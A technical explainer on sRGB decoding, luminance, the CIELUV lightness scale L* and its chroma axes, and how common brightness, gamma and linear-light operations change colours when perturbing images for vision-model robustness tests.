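# Perceptual colour spaces for controlled image perturbation in robustness tests: CIELUV, its lightness scale L*, and Jzazbz

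## Pixels, luminance and lightness

A colour space is a coordinate system that specifies each colour with three numbers. Engineers built most colour spaces around cameras, screens and printers, but a perceptual colour space is based on human judgments and is designed so that equal numerical distances look about equally large. Two examples are CIELUV, which the International Commission on Illumination (CIE) adopted in 1976, and Jzazbz, from 2017. Both have a separate axis for lightness. Testers of computer vision models can use these spaces to change an image by a known amount and record whether the model's output changes.

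Such an evaluation is a robustness test. Suppose a classifier, a model that assigns a label to an image, correctly labels a photograph "dog". The tester darkens the photograph in small steps, running the classifier after each one, until the label changes at the sixth step. The darkening is the perturbation, and its size is the severity. The tester has to report how much darker each step was, because nobody else can interpret "six steps" and the count does not carry over to the next photograph.

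A tester could measure a change to an image in stored pixel values, in physical light, or in how light the image looks to a person. These units give different results. Halving the pixel values of a mid-grey reduces the light from the screen to less than a quarter of its previous level, but the grey looks roughly half as light to a viewer.

### What a pixel stores

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels. In an ordinary colour file, each pixel holds three whole numbers between 0 and 255, called code values, one each for red, green and blue. A standard defines what light these values represent, and for most files that standard is sRGB. Cameras commonly produce sRGB images, so an image that comes with no further information is probably sRGB too, according to Image Engineering's technical note *Color Spaces sRGB and CIE-XYZ*.

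In *A Standard Default Color Space for the Internet*, Stokes, Anderson and colleagues (1996) proposed sRGB on behalf of Hewlett-Packard and Microsoft, because many image files did not include a description of their colours and many formats never would. They modelled it on the average computer monitor of the time, a cathode-ray tube, and the International Electrotechnical Commission later turned the proposal into a formal standard. sRGB specifies the exact red, green and blue that the three numbers control (the primaries), the white that these make together at full strength, and a transfer function, the curve that relates code values to amounts of light.

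To decode a pixel, a program divides each code value by 255 to get a number V between 0 and 1, and then finds the linear light C, a value proportional to physical light:

C = V / 12.92, if V ≤ 0.04045

C = ((V + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4, if V > 0.04045

To write a changed image back to a file, the program runs the curve the other way, in the form that the International Color Consortium's *sRGB* registry entry gives:

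V = 12.92 C, if C ≤ 0.0031308

V = 1.055 C^(1/2.4) − 0.055, if C > 0.0031308

It then multiplies V by 255 and rounds. The published constants are slightly rounded, as Nayuki's *sRGB transform library* points out, so the two decoding branches differ by about 2 × 10⁻⁹ of full white where they meet, which is too little to matter in a file with 256 levels. An error that could matter appears in *How to interpret the sRGB color space*, a note for makers of colour profiles. Its decoding line for dark blues has 12.02 instead of 12.92, and copying it makes blues in the deepest shadows about 7 per cent too strong.

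The straight branch covers only codes 0 to 10. Without it, the encoding curve would be infinitely steep at black. The two branches together lie close to a plain power of 2.2, which many programs use as a shortcut. At code 100 the shortcut's error is under 0.1%, but at code 10 it gives 0.0008 where the standard gives 0.0030, little more than a quarter of the correct light. A test that darkens images moves many pixels into those low codes, so the full formula is worth using here.

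The sRGB curve gives dark tones more code values than a linear encoding would. Stokes and colleagues calculated that if code values were proportional to light, a middle grey would land on code 46. That would leave 46 levels for everything darker and more than 200 for everything lighter, and smooth shadows would break up into visible bands. The sRGB curve moves the same grey near the middle of the range. The Python library Colour returns 0.4614 for a linear value of 0.18, which is code 118. Stokes and colleagues therefore distinguished two working spaces, linear light for operations that imitate optics, and encoded values, which they described as nearly uniform to the eye, for visual work and compression. Whether a tester can use code values alone depends on how close to uniform they are, especially for strong colours.

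### From code values to luminance

Equal amounts of red, green and blue light are not equally visible. The eye responds far more strongly to green wavelengths than to blue ones, and luminance, written Y, is light weighted by that sensitivity. For an sRGB pixel it is a weighted sum of the three linear values:

Y = 0.2126 R + 0.7152 G + 0.0722 B

The weights add up to 1, so white has a luminance of 1. A pure green pixel has a luminance of 0.72 and a pure blue one only 0.07, although both have one channel at 255 and the other two at 0.

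Consider a pixel with code values (200, 100, 50), a burnt orange. Decoding it runs as follows.

| Channel | Code value | V | Linear light | Weight | Share of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 200 | 0.7843 | 0.5776 | 0.2126 | 0.1228 |
| Green | 100 | 0.3922 | 0.1274 | 0.7152 | 0.0911 |
| Blue | 50 | 0.1961 | 0.0319 | 0.0722 | 0.0023 |

The shares add up to Y = 0.2162. The red code is twice the green code, but the red light is about four and a half times the green light, so red supplies more than half of the luminance despite having a smaller weight than green. The grey (128, 128, 128) has almost exactly the same luminance, 0.2159.

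The order of the two operations matters. Some software applies the weights directly to the code values, which gives 117.65 for the orange pixel. A grey with that code has a luminance of 0.180, about 17 per cent below the pixel's true luminance. Both orders give the same result for greys, because all three channels are equal, so testing on grey images will not reveal the mistake.

Linear values at least let a tester state a change in light exactly. To halve the light of the orange pixel, a program multiplies its three linear values by 0.5 and encodes them again, which gives (146, 71, 34). Halving the code values instead would give (100, 50, 25), which has 23 per cent of the original light.

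So far Y has been relative to white. The CIE's lighting vocabulary entry *luminance* (2020) gives absolute luminance in candelas per square metre (cd/m²). On the sRGB reference display, which has a white of 80 cd/m², the orange pixel has a luminance of about 17 cd/m². On a screen with a white of 300 cd/m², the same file produces about 65 cd/m². An image file of this kind therefore determines only relative luminance, and a tester who needs absolute values, as Jzazbz requires, has to assume a display.

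### Brightness and lightness

Luminance is a physical measurement of light, weighted by the eye's sensitivity. Brightness and lightness are perceptions, and everyday speech mixes them up. The CIE's *brightness* (2020) defines brightness as the degree to which an area seems to give off light, whether it is a lamp, a window or a sheet of paper. The CIE's *lightness* (2020) defines lightness as an area's brightness judged against that of something white under the same illumination, and adds that only colours seen in relation to others have lightness.

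Viewers judge a surface's lightness against the white of its surroundings. A white page in a dim room therefore looks lighter than a grey pavement at noon, even though it looks less bright and may well send less light to the eye. Turning down the lamp over a printed page changes its lightness very little, because the ink, the paper and the reference white all lose the same fraction of their light. Darkening an image file does lower the photograph's lightness, because the white of the screen, in the window frame or in the unaltered picture alongside, stays the same. Calculations of lightness for image files therefore use the encoding's own white, code 255 in all three channels, as a fixed reference while the image changes.

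Lightness grows much more slowly than luminance. Stokes and colleagues specified a grey with 20 per cent of white's luminance for the area around an image, and noted that this is close to 50 on L*, the CIE lightness scale used in CIELUV, which runs from 0 for black to 100 for white. A grey with a fifth of white's luminance therefore looks about half as light as white. L* is 52 at 20 per cent of white's luminance, 69 at 40 per cent and 92 at 80 per cent, so each doubling of luminance raises L* by only about a third.

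For the tester with the dog photograph, "half the light" therefore describes a step exactly but is a poor guide to how large the step looks. The encoded values are a better guide than one might expect, because the sRGB curve compresses light in roughly the way that vision does.

### XYZ and the white point

Luminance leaves out colour: the orange pixel and the grey (128, 128, 128) come out practically equal. The CIE's coordinates of 1931, X, Y and Z, supply the rest. They rest on experiments in which people adjusted mixtures of three lights until the mixture matched a given colour, and two lights with the same XYZ look the same to the CIE's standard observer under the same viewing conditions, even if their spectra differ. Y is the luminance already computed, and the other two come from the same linear values with different weights:

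X = 0.4124 R + 0.3576 G + 0.1805 B

Z = 0.0193 R + 0.1192 G + 0.9505 B

For the orange pixel this gives XYZ = (0.2895, 0.2162, 0.0567). Z is low because the pixel contains little blue light. CIELUV and Jzazbz are both computed from XYZ, so a program must do this decoding for either one.

Interpreting those three numbers requires knowing which white they refer to. *White point* (2020), an entry in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, describes the white point as the colour to which a space normalises its values. For sRGB it is D65, a standard form of daylight, with XYZ = (0.9505, 1, 1.089).

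Colour-management software often converts colours to D50, a yellower white that printers favour, with XYZ = (0.9642, 1, 0.8249). With the conversion matrix in *How to interpret the sRGB color space*, the orange pixel then becomes (0.305, 0.222, 0.043). Both the D65 and D50 values are correct, but a tester who puts D50 values into a formula defined for D65 will measure a colour shift that is not in the image.

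### Hue, chroma and gamut

Besides lightness, a colour has hue and chroma. Hue is its similarity to red, yellow, green or blue, or to a blend of two neighbouring hues among these; the orange pixel lies between red and yellow. Chroma is how strongly the colour differs from a grey of the same lightness. In a perceptual space, hue is the direction from the grey axis and chroma is the distance from it, so a perturbation meant to change only lightness should move a pixel parallel to that axis.

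It cannot always do so, because an encoding or a display can produce only a limited set of colours, called its gamut. In sRGB each linear channel must lie between 0 and 1, and a converter clips values outside that range. The orange pixel has a linear red value of 0.5776, so a tester can multiply its light by at most 1.73 before red reaches 1. Beyond that point green and blue keep rising while red stays at 1, so the pixel gets paler and yellower as well as lighter.

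### Just-noticeable differences and uniformity

Measuring severity as the visible size of a change requires a unit based on what observers can see. The just-noticeable difference (JND) is the smallest change that an observer reliably detects. Over a wide range of light levels, it is roughly a constant fraction of the starting level, so a brighter patch needs a larger absolute change to be noticed. Its value depends on the method of measurement, the luminance and the viewing conditions, including the light to which the eye has adapted (CIE, *luminance difference threshold*, 2020). A claim that a perturbation amounts to "three JNDs" is therefore incomplete without the conditions under which the JND was measured.

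A colour space is perceptually uniform if equal distances in it correspond to equal perceived differences. Electropedia's entry for *uniform colour space* (2020) requires only that equal distances be "intended to represent" equal differences, at or above the threshold of visibility. The weaker wording is sensible because uniformity is a design goal that each space meets to some measurable degree. A space that is uniform at the threshold may not be uniform for larger steps, and the steps that change a classifier's output may be many times the smallest visible one.

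XYZ does badly by this standard. The CIE designed it to specify colours, with the same numbers for colours that match, and without regard to the distance between colours that do not. Along the luminance axis alone, a step from Y = 0.1 to Y = 0.2 raises L* by 14 points, while an equal step from 0.8 to 0.9 raises it by 4.

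## CIELUV and its lightness scale L*

According to ISO/CIE's *Colorimetry* (2024), the current standard for CIELUV, the CIE introduced CIELUV and CIELAB in 1976 because XYZ is far from uniform. Both spaces start from XYZ and share the same lightness axis, L*.

In CIELUV, luminance alone determines L*. The other two axes, u* and v*, locate a colour relative to grey. A strong red has a large positive u*, and a strong blue has a large negative v*. The formulas for u* and v* contain L* as a factor, so lightness and colour are not fully independent. A tester who changes L* therefore has to decide whether to keep u* and v* fixed or scale them with L*.

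### From luminance to L*

L* depends on the ratio of a colour's luminance, Y, to the luminance of the reference white, Yn. For an sRGB image Yn is 1, so the ratio is just the pixel's Y. The formula has two branches:

L* = 116 (Y/Yn)^(1/3) − 16, if Y/Yn > (6/29)³

L* = (29/3)³ (Y/Yn), if Y/Yn ≤ (6/29)³

In decimals, the branches meet at Y/Yn = 0.008856, and the lower one has a slope of 903.3. The orange pixel with code values (200, 100, 50) has a Y of 0.2162. The cube root of that is 0.6002, so L* is 116 × 0.6002 − 16 = 53.6.

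The CIE's lighting vocabulary (2020) gives the same curve in another form that programmers often see: L* = 116 f(Y/Yn) − 16, where f is the cube root above the break and (841/108)(Y/Yn) + 4/29 below it. Multiplying out the lower branch gives the straight line above, because 116 × 4/29 is exactly 16, which cancels the −16. Many programs round 841/108 to 7.787 and (6/29)³ to 0.008856. The rounded constants leave a gap of less than 0.0001 of an L* unit where the branches meet, too small for any image test to detect. The CIE's general recommendations on colour measurement (2004) still use whole-number ratios in both directions to avoid rounding errors.

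To get from a chosen L* back to luminance, a program inverts each branch:

Y/Yn = ((L* + 16)/116)³, if L* > 8

Y/Yn = (3/29)³ L*, if L* ≤ 8

A grey with an L* of 50, halfway up the scale, has a luminance of (66/116)³, or 0.184, relative to white. This is about 18 per cent, like the grey card that photographers use to set exposure. The nearest sRGB grey is code 119. A grey with half of white's luminance has an L* of 76.

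The L* curve compresses light less than the cube root in its formula suggests, because the formula also subtracts 16. Above the break, the power law that best matches the curve at a given point has an exponent of (L* + 16)/(3L*), which is 0.60 at L* = 20, 0.44 at L* = 50 and 0.39 at white. The exponent at L* = 50 is very close to 1/2.2, the simple power that approximates the sRGB encoding, so encoded greys are a fair substitute for lightness.

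### The judgments behind the curve

The numbers 116 and 16 come from fitting a curve to people's judgments of grey samples. Most of the evidence is in the Munsell system, a collection of colour samples that A. H. Munsell conceived in 1905 for specifying colours and teaching students about them. Its lightness scale, called value, runs from 0 for black to 10 for white in steps meant to look equal. Today's samples are based on an extensive study by a committee of the Optical Society of America, according to *Color Appearance and Color Difference Specification*. In the committee's 1943 report, Sidney Newhall, Dorothy Nickerson and Deane Judd expressed luminance as a fifth-degree polynomial in value.

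That polynomial gives luminance as a function of lightness, so finding the lightness for a measured luminance requires a numerical solution. Seymour (2015) points this out in *Working Toward a Color Space Built on DE2000*, while surveying the formulas that came before L*.

Simpler curves had existed since the nineteenth century. Ernst Weber concluded in 1834 that people can tell two weights apart if they differ by more than about 3 per cent, and in 1860 Gustav Fechner turned this into a law that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. A logarithm fails for very dark colours because it falls without limit as luminance approaches zero, while the eye's response levels off. According to Seymour, the response levels off because the eye produces some signal even in a completely dark room, and because light from bright areas scatters inside the eye onto the image of dark ones. In the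 1950s S. S. Stevens proposed instead that sensation grows as the stimulus raised to some power, usually less than 1.

At Eastman Kodak, J. H. Ladd and J. E. Pinney wanted a lightness scale for television. In 1955 they found that an exponent of 0.352 suited the Munsell data, and they simplified it to a cube root. Günter Wyszecki then used a cube root in the colour space that the CIE adopted in 1964, where the symbol for lightness is W*:

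W* = 25 Y^(1/3) − 17, with Y as a percentage of white

In the same units, L* is 24.99 Y^(1/3) − 16, so the 1976 scale is almost exactly the 1964 scale raised by one unit, which puts white at 100 instead of 99.

Both scales subtract a constant because no pure power law fits the darkest Munsell samples. Shifting the curve down and stretching it again made it fit them well. The result is roughly ten times Munsell value. It describes visible steps between greys, so one unit of L* was not defined as a just-noticeable difference. Seymour calls the choice of 100 units "somewhat arbitrary".

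### The straight line near black

The cube-root part of the L* formula subtracts 16, so without the lower branch L* would be negative wherever Y/Yn is below (16/116)³, or about 0.0026. Seymour considers this a small matter in practice, because surfaces that dark are rare and look almost black. It matters more for image files, because every sRGB grey from code 0 to code 8 would have a negative lightness, and a test that darkens images produces many such pixels.

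H. Pauli proposed the remedy in 1976: a straight line that starts at zero and touches the curve without a corner. Only one line does this. Its slope, L* divided by Y/Yn, must equal the slope of the curve at the point of contact. Writing r for the cube root of Y/Yn, that condition is

116 r − 16 = (116/3) r

and its solution is r = 6/29, at which L* is exactly 8. The break and the slope of 903.3 therefore follow from the numbers 116 and 16, and nobody had to measure anything further to obtain them.

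For the same reason, little evidence supports the line. Stenius (1978), in *A study in black*, compared four approximations to L* for luminances below 1 per cent of white. Making the two branches agree in height and slope gave a considerably worse fit to Munsell value than allowing a break at the join. Seymour adds that human vision is very unlikely to switch from one law to another in this way, and that no data support the use of two functions.

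In sRGB, greys with codes 0 to 23 fall on the straight line. A step of 3 L* units among them has weaker support than the same step in the mid-tones, so a tester whose results depend on very dark images should trust it less. The smooth join is still useful in practice. If the curve jumped, a pixel crossing the break would gain or lose a fixed amount of L* for a negligible change in light, and the stated severity would be wrong by that amount.

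### Chromaticity, u* and v*

To describe chromaticity, the colour of a light apart from its luminance, CIELUV uses two ratios of XYZ:

u′ = 4X / (X + 15Y + 3Z)

v′ = 9Y / (X + 15Y + 3Z)

Doubling X, Y and Z doubles the numerator and denominator of each fraction, so brighter and dimmer versions of the same light have the same u′ and v′. Plotting v′ against u′ gives a chromaticity diagram on which mixtures of any two lights lie on the straight line between them. According to the CIE, equal distances on this diagram match equal perceived differences more closely than on the older x, y diagram, provided the colours being compared have almost the same luminance.

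CIELUV then measures how far a colour lies from the reference white, whose coordinates are u′n and v′n, and multiplies by lightness:

u* = 13 L* (u′ − u′n)

v* = 13 L* (v′ − v′n)

For the orange pixel, X + 15Y + 3Z is 3.703, so u′ is 0.3127 and v′ is 0.5256. The sRGB white, D65, has u′n = 0.1978 and v′n = 0.4683. The differences are 0.1149 and 0.0572, and multiplying them by 13 × 53.63 gives u* = 80.1 and v* = 39.9.

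The factor L* is included because differences in chromaticity are harder to see between dark colours. Full-strength red and full-strength blue are about 250 units apart in CIELUV. The dark pixels with code values (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) have the same two chromaticities, but they are only 0.2 units apart and both look black. The factor 13 sets how much chromaticity counts relative to lightness. At L* = 50, a move of 0.0015 on the chromaticity diagram counts as much as one unit of L*, and at L* = 100 half that move is enough.

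### Chroma, hue, saturation and distance

Chroma, the distance from the grey axis, follows directly from u* and v*:

C*uv = √(u*² + v*²)

Hue is the angle around that axis:

h_uv = arctan(v*/u*)

A program needs to compute the hue angle with atan2, which uses the signs of u* and v* separately, because ordinary arctan returns the same angle for a colour and its opposite across the grey axis.

Saturation is chroma relative to lightness, and it depends only on chromaticity:

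s_uv = C*uv / L* = 13 √((u′ − u′n)² + (v′ − v′n)²)

The orange pixel and the grey with almost the same luminance then compare as follows.

| | Orange (200, 100, 50) | Grey (128, 128, 128) |
|---|---|---|
| L* | 53.6 | 53.6 |
| u′, v′ | 0.3127, 0.5256 | 0.1978, 0.4683 |
| u*, v* | 80.1, 39.9 | 0, 0 |
| Chroma | 89.5 | 0 |
| Hue angle | 26.5° | undefined |
| Saturation | 1.67 | 0 |

The colour difference between two pixels is the straight-line distance between their positions:

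ΔE*uv = √((ΔL*)² + (Δu*)² + (Δv*)²)

Between the orange and the grey it is 89.5, practically all of it chroma. A tester can also split the distance into lightness, chroma and hue, which shows whether a perturbation has changed something it was supposed to leave alone. For this purpose the CIE converts the change in hue angle, Δh, into a length:

ΔH*uv = 2 √(C*₁ C*₂) sin(Δh/2)

where C*₁ and C*₂ are the two chromas. The squares of ΔL*, ΔC* and ΔH* then add up to the square of ΔE*uv. The angle itself cannot go into that sum, since a turn of 10 degrees is a large change for a vivid colour and an invisible one for a near-grey.

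### Why 1976 produced two spaces

According to ISO/CIE, industries were using different colour spaces and difference formulas by the 1970s, and the CIE wanted to unify them but could not agree on a single space. Television and lighting engineers worked with mixtures of coloured lights, so they valued a chromaticity diagram in which mixtures of two lights lie on the straight line between them. CIELUV has such a diagram, but CIELAB does not. Makers of paints, dyes and textiles already set their tolerances with formulas close to CIELAB. The CIE therefore recommended either space, "pending the development of an improved coordinate system".

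The CIE's revised standard for CIELUV, published in June 2024, still uses the 1976 space. The fourth edition of the CIE's *Colorimetry* replaced the third (2004) in 2018. For small differences between surface colours, the CIE has moved to CIEDE2000, a correction built on CIELAB.

The CIE defines L* for CIELAB with exactly the same formula, so a lightness step of 10 means the same in both spaces. The colour axes of CIELAB apply the function f from the L* formula to all three coordinates:

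a* = 500 [f(X/Xn) − f(Y/Yn)]

b* = 200 [f(Y/Yn) − f(Z/Zn)]

The orange pixel has a* = 36.3 and b* = 45.4, so its chroma is 58 in CIELAB, compared with 89 in CIELUV. A colour shift measured in one space therefore cannot be compared with one measured in the other.

CIELAB divides X, Y and Z by the corresponding values for white, while CIELUV subtracts the chromaticity of white from that of the colour. Either method puts white and the greys at zero on both colour axes. Subtraction can cause large errors in strong colours when coordinates computed for one white are used with another.

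Suppose a program uses the orange's L*, u* and v* to find the matching colour under illuminant A, the CIE's standard incandescent light. The white of illuminant A is at u′ = 0.256 and v′ = 0.524. Adding the orange's offsets gives u′ = 0.371 and v′ = 0.582, which convert to XYZ with Z = −0.07. No real light has a negative Z. The same calculation in CIELAB gives Z = 0.019 and an ordinary orange. This problem does not arise in a robustness test that uses only sRGB files and the D65 white, but a test that simulates a change of lighting should not do so by swapping the white in CIELUV.

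### Two ways to hold colour fixed

A tester who wants to change only the lightness of a pixel can keep u* and v* fixed, which moves the pixel parallel to the L* axis, or keep u′ and v′ fixed, which preserves its chromaticity. The two methods give the same result only for greys. Because u* = 13 L* (u′ − u′n), and v* is defined in the same way, changing the L* of any other colour must change either the pair (u*, v*) or the pair (u′, v′).

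Lowering L* while keeping u* and v* fixed moves a pixel's chromaticity away from white. Saturation is chroma divided by L*, and chroma stays constant here, so saturation rises in inverse proportion to L*. The pixel becomes darker and more vivid for its lightness. It becomes paler if L* rises.

Keeping u′ and v′ fixed is the same as scaling linear light. If u′ and v′ stay put and Y changes by a factor k, then X and Z must change by k too, because chromaticity determines the ratios between X, Y and Z. The linear red, green and blue values are weighted sums of X, Y and Z, so they also change by k. Above L* = 8 the factor is

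k = ((L*new + 16) / (L*old + 16))³

Lowering the orange from 53.6 to 43.6 requires k = 0.628. The table shows both methods for steps of 10 units in each direction.

| New L* | Kept fixed | Code values | Chroma | Saturation | ΔE*uv from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43.6 | u*, v* | (171, 74, below 0) | 89.5 | 2.05 | 10.0 |
| 43.6 | u′, v′ | (162, 80, 39) | 72.8 | 1.67 | 19.5 |
| 63.6 | u*, v* | (229, 126, 83) | 89.5 | 1.41 | 10.0 |
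| 63.6 | u′, v′ | (239, 121, 62) | 106.2 | 1.67 | 19.5 |

The first row has no exact sRGB version because it would need a negative amount of blue light, which the converter has to clip to zero. Scaling linear light down by a factor k below 1 never causes this, because channels between 0 and 1 stay in that range.

The last column bears on what "severity" means. With u* and v* fixed, the colour difference equals the lightness step. With u′ and v′ fixed, chroma changes along with lightness, and the total distance is

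ΔE*uv = |ΔL*| √(1 + s_uv²)

When L* changes at constant chromaticity, the CIELUV distance between the old and new colours is 1.95 times the lightness step for the orange and 4.2 times for the pure blue of sRGB. A perturbation of 10 units of L* therefore moves the grey parts of an image by a distance of 10 and the most vivid parts by up to about 40.

Both methods are valid, but they suit different tests. Dimming the lamp over a scene, or shortening the exposure of a camera with a linear sensor, scales linear light and leaves u′ and v′ unchanged, so a viewer sees the same orange object in less light. No simple change of lighting moves every colour parallel to the L* axis, so a test meant to imitate illumination should keep chromaticity fixed. Keeping u* and v* fixed suits a test meant to move each pixel by the same distance in CIELUV, regardless of its colour.

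Even with constant chromaticity, the multiplier k differs from pixel to pixel. Lowering L* by 10 requires k = 0.72 for a light grey at L* = 80 and k = 0.38 for a dark grey at L* = 20. Multiplying a whole image by a single factor changes L* more in light pixels than in dark ones. For example, halving all the light lowers white by 24 units of L* and the dark grey by only 7.

### What happens at black

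Black has an L* of 0, so its u* and v* are also 0. Its chromaticity is undefined, because X, Y and Z are all zero and the formulas for u′ and v′ divide zero by zero. The conversion back to XYZ also divides by zero, since it finds u′ from u* by dividing by 13 L*. A program must handle black as a special case, normally by setting u* and v* to zero in the forward conversion and returning zero for X, Y and Z in the reverse.

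If u* and v* stay fixed as L* is lowered, the colour becomes physically impossible well before it reaches black. As L* shrinks, u′ and v′ have to move further from white to keep u* and v* constant. For the orange pixel, Z becomes negative once L* is below 39.1, less than 15 units under its starting point, and no light or display could produce the resulting colour. At L* = 10 the chromaticity would be u′ = 0.81 and v′ = 0.78, far beyond the spectral colours. If u′ and v′ stay fixed instead, chroma falls in proportion to L* and the orange fades to black without this problem.

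Lightening very dark pixels reverses the advantage. The pixel (1, 0, 0) looks black, and its single unit of red may come only from sensor noise or compression, but it has the chromaticity of pure red. Raising its L* by 10 with u′ and v′ fixed turns it into (65, 0, 0), a visible dark red. The same step with u* and v* fixed gives about (28, 27, 27), which is almost grey. A test that brightens shadows at constant chromaticity can therefore add coloured specks to them, and these specks, rather than the added lightness, might change a model's output.

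### What L* leaves out

L* depends only on the ratio of a pixel's luminance to that of white, but the lightness people see also depends on other factors. The CIE therefore limits its 1976 spaces to comparisons between object colours of the same size and shape, seen in surroundings between white and middle grey by an observer adapted to something close to daylight. A photograph on a screen departs from these conditions in several ways.

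L* does not account for a pixel's surroundings, which affect how light it looks. A grey patch looks darker on a white background than on a black one, although its L* is the same on both. Light scattered inside the eye has the opposite effect, because it lightens dark areas next to bright ones. Seymour gives the example of a small black area that registers as 2 per cent reflectance (L* of 15) among other black areas, but as 5 per cent (L* of 27) when light from a white surround scatters over it. The area around the whole image also matters, so a picture looks different in a dark cinema than on a white page. Later CIE models of colour appearance, such as CIECAM02, take the background and the surround as inputs. Because L* does not, a perturbation to one region of an image can change how light the adjoining regions look without changing their L*.

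Strong colours tend to look lighter than greys of equal luminance, an effect called the Helmholtz–Kohlrausch effect. Pure sRGB blue and the grey with code 76 both have an L* of 32, but the blue looks clearly lighter to most viewers. An extension to CIECAM97s, the CIE's 1997 appearance model, was meant to correct for this by raising the computed lightness as chroma increases. The correction is zero for yellow and greatest across the blues. L* has no such correction, so a test that removes colour from an image at constant L* may also make its vivid areas look darker.

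A pixel at code 255 has an L* of 100 whether it shows a white shirt or a lamp filament. Under the ISO/CIE standard, however, CIELUV as a whole does not apply to areas that, like the filament, appear to emit light, or to areas that reflect it like a mirror. Only u′, v′, hue and saturation remain valid for them. The standard covers screens as long as they show pictures of objects, with a perfectly reflecting white object scaled to Y = 100. Headlights, neon signs and glints on water are outside its scope, so a lightness step has no well-defined visual size in the most conspicuous parts of a night-time street scene.

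L* also does not measure the absolute amount of light. A file has the same L* values on a dim laptop and a bright monitor, although people can distinguish more levels of grey on the monitor. At low light levels, rods, the receptors for night vision, begin to contribute to sight, but the standard observer behind XYZ does not include them. For colour matches over large fields in daylight, the CIE expects the influence of rods to fade above about 10 cd/m² and to be gone at about 200 cd/m². On the sRGB reference display, whose white is 80 cd/m², every pixel with an L* below 42 emits less than 10 cd/m².

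## What scaling raw pixel values does to an image

A program can darken a photograph by multiplying its code values, subtracting a constant from them, or raising them to a power. It can also decode the values to linear light and multiply those. Software often calls any of these operations "brightness", but they produce different pictures. The table shows the effect of one darkening of each kind on two greys and the orange pixel (200, 100, 50). The last two columns give the orange's hue angle and saturation in CIELUV.

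| Operation | L* of grey 60 | L* of grey 200 | L* of orange | Hue | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 80.6 | 53.6 | 26.5° | 1.67 |
| Codes × 0.5 | 11.3 | 42.4 | 26.9 | 27.6° | 1.52 |
| Codes − 50 | 2.7 | 62.1 | 35.5 | 20.4° | 2.40 |
| Gamma of 2 | 4.0 | 64.7 | 35.3 | 16.2° | 2.69 |
| Linear light × 0.5 | 16.8 | 60.7 | 39.3 | 26.5° | 1.67 |

### Multiplying code values

Halving the code values lowers the light grey by 38 units of L* and the dark grey by 14. Each loses roughly half of its lightness, so the lighter grey falls further. The same scaling therefore changes a snow scene far more than a night scene. It also reduces contrast, narrowing the gap between the two greys from 55 units to 31.

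Scaling raw pixel values mostly preserves chromaticity. If the sRGB curve were a pure power of 2.2, multiplying every pixel value by m would multiply all three linear channels by m^2.2 and leave chromaticity unchanged. The real curve has an offset, so the orange loses a little saturation.

Factors above 1 cause more trouble because they can clip channels. Multiplying the orange by 1.5 gives (300, 150, 75), which a file has to store as (255, 150, 75). Without clipping, the hue angle would have stayed at 26° and L* would have reached 78. After clipping, the hue angle is 33°, which is noticeably yellower, and L* is only 72. At this factor, every channel value above 170 clips, so the damage depends on how many pixels in the photograph have such values.

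Current benchmarks make much larger brightness changes. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tests vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It multiplies brightness by 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 to darken images and by 1.3, 1.7 and 2.5 to lighten them. If the factors are applied to code values, as is usual, the factor of 0.1 lowers the light grey by 74 units of L* and the dark grey by 24, and the factor of 2.5 clips every code value above 102.

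### Adding a constant

Adding the same number to every code value changes the lightness of greys much more evenly than scaling does. Adding 50 raises the L* of grey 60 by 21 units and that of grey 200 by 18. It also preserves the differences between code values until pixels reach the end of the range, where detail disappears. Adding 50 turns every grey from 205 upwards white, and subtracting 50 turns every grey up to 50 black.

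Adding the same constant to all three channels moves a colour roughly parallel to the L* axis. The earlier step of 10 L* units with u* and v* fixed raised the orange's channels by similar amounts, 29, 26 and 33 codes, to (229, 126, 83). Adding 50 to each of the orange's original values gives (250, 150, 100). Chroma barely changes, from 89.5 to 88.5, but saturation drops from 1.67 to 1.24 and the colour looks paler. Subtracting a constant makes colours more saturated because it removes a larger share of the weakest channel. Subtracting 50 from the orange removes a quarter of its red value and all of its blue.

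The brightness layer in TensorFlow, a machine learning library, uses this additive method. Its factor runs from −1, which makes any image black, to +1, which makes it white, so a factor of 0.2 adds 51 to each code. Under a multiplicative definition, a factor of 0.2 would reduce each code to a fifth of its value, so readers of a paper that reports only "brightness 0.2" cannot tell whether the images got lighter or darker.

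### Gamma adjustment

A gamma adjustment raises each channel, scaled to run from 0 to 1, to a power:

V_new = V^γ

Gamma adjustment leaves black and white unchanged and clips no values, which makes it attractive for tests. It changes mid-tones the most. A γ of 2 lowers L* by 26 units at pixel value 128, 21 at 60 and 16 at 200.

The drawback is that gamma changes colours. The orange's red code is twice its green code, and squaring makes it four times as large. This gives about (157, 39, 10), a deep red with 1.6 times the original saturation. Values of γ below 1 wash colours out. Pixels whose channels are all at 0 or 255, such as pure red or pure yellow, do not change, so a flat graphic in those colours would pass any gamma test because it had not been altered.

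In *VLM-RobustBench*, γ values of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 lighten the image, and values of 1.3, 2 and 3 darken it. Some programs use 1/γ as the exponent, which reverses the effect, so a tester should report the formula along with the value of γ.

### Multiplying linear light

Scaling linear light by a factor k preserves chromaticity unless a channel clips, but it changes the L* of light pixels more than that of dark ones. Halving the light lowers the L* of grey 200 by 20 units and that of grey 60 by 8.5.

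Multiplying linear light by a factor k has nearly the same effect as multiplying code values. Halving the code value of grey 200 lowers its L* by 38 units. Scaling linear light produces the same drop when k is 0.22, and grey 60 then falls by 16 units instead of the 14 it loses when its code value is halved. The advantage of scaling linear light is that k has a physical meaning. A k of 0.5 is one photographic stop, the same change as halving the exposure time.

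Lightening runs into white here too. Kinoshita and Kiya (2019), in *Scene Segmentation-Based Luminance Adjustment for Multi-Exposure Image Fusion*, met this problem when they generated extra exposures of a scene in software. They decode the sRGB values and choose a multiplier that brings the geometric mean luminance of one region to 0.18, a middle grey. Because the scaled luminance t often exceeds the maximum that a file can store, they then compress it with a tone-mapping curve:

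f(t) = t/(1 + t) × (1 + t/M²)

M is the highest scaled luminance in the image, and the curve maps it to exactly 1. Suppose the program doubles the luminance of a picture that contains white, so that M is 2. After tone mapping, grey 60 has 88 per cent more luminance than it had originally, grey 200 has 20 per cent more, and white is unchanged. Tone mapping avoids clipping, but the result is no longer a simple change of exposure, so a tester who uses it should report the curve as part of the perturbation.

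### Raising V in HSV or L in HLS

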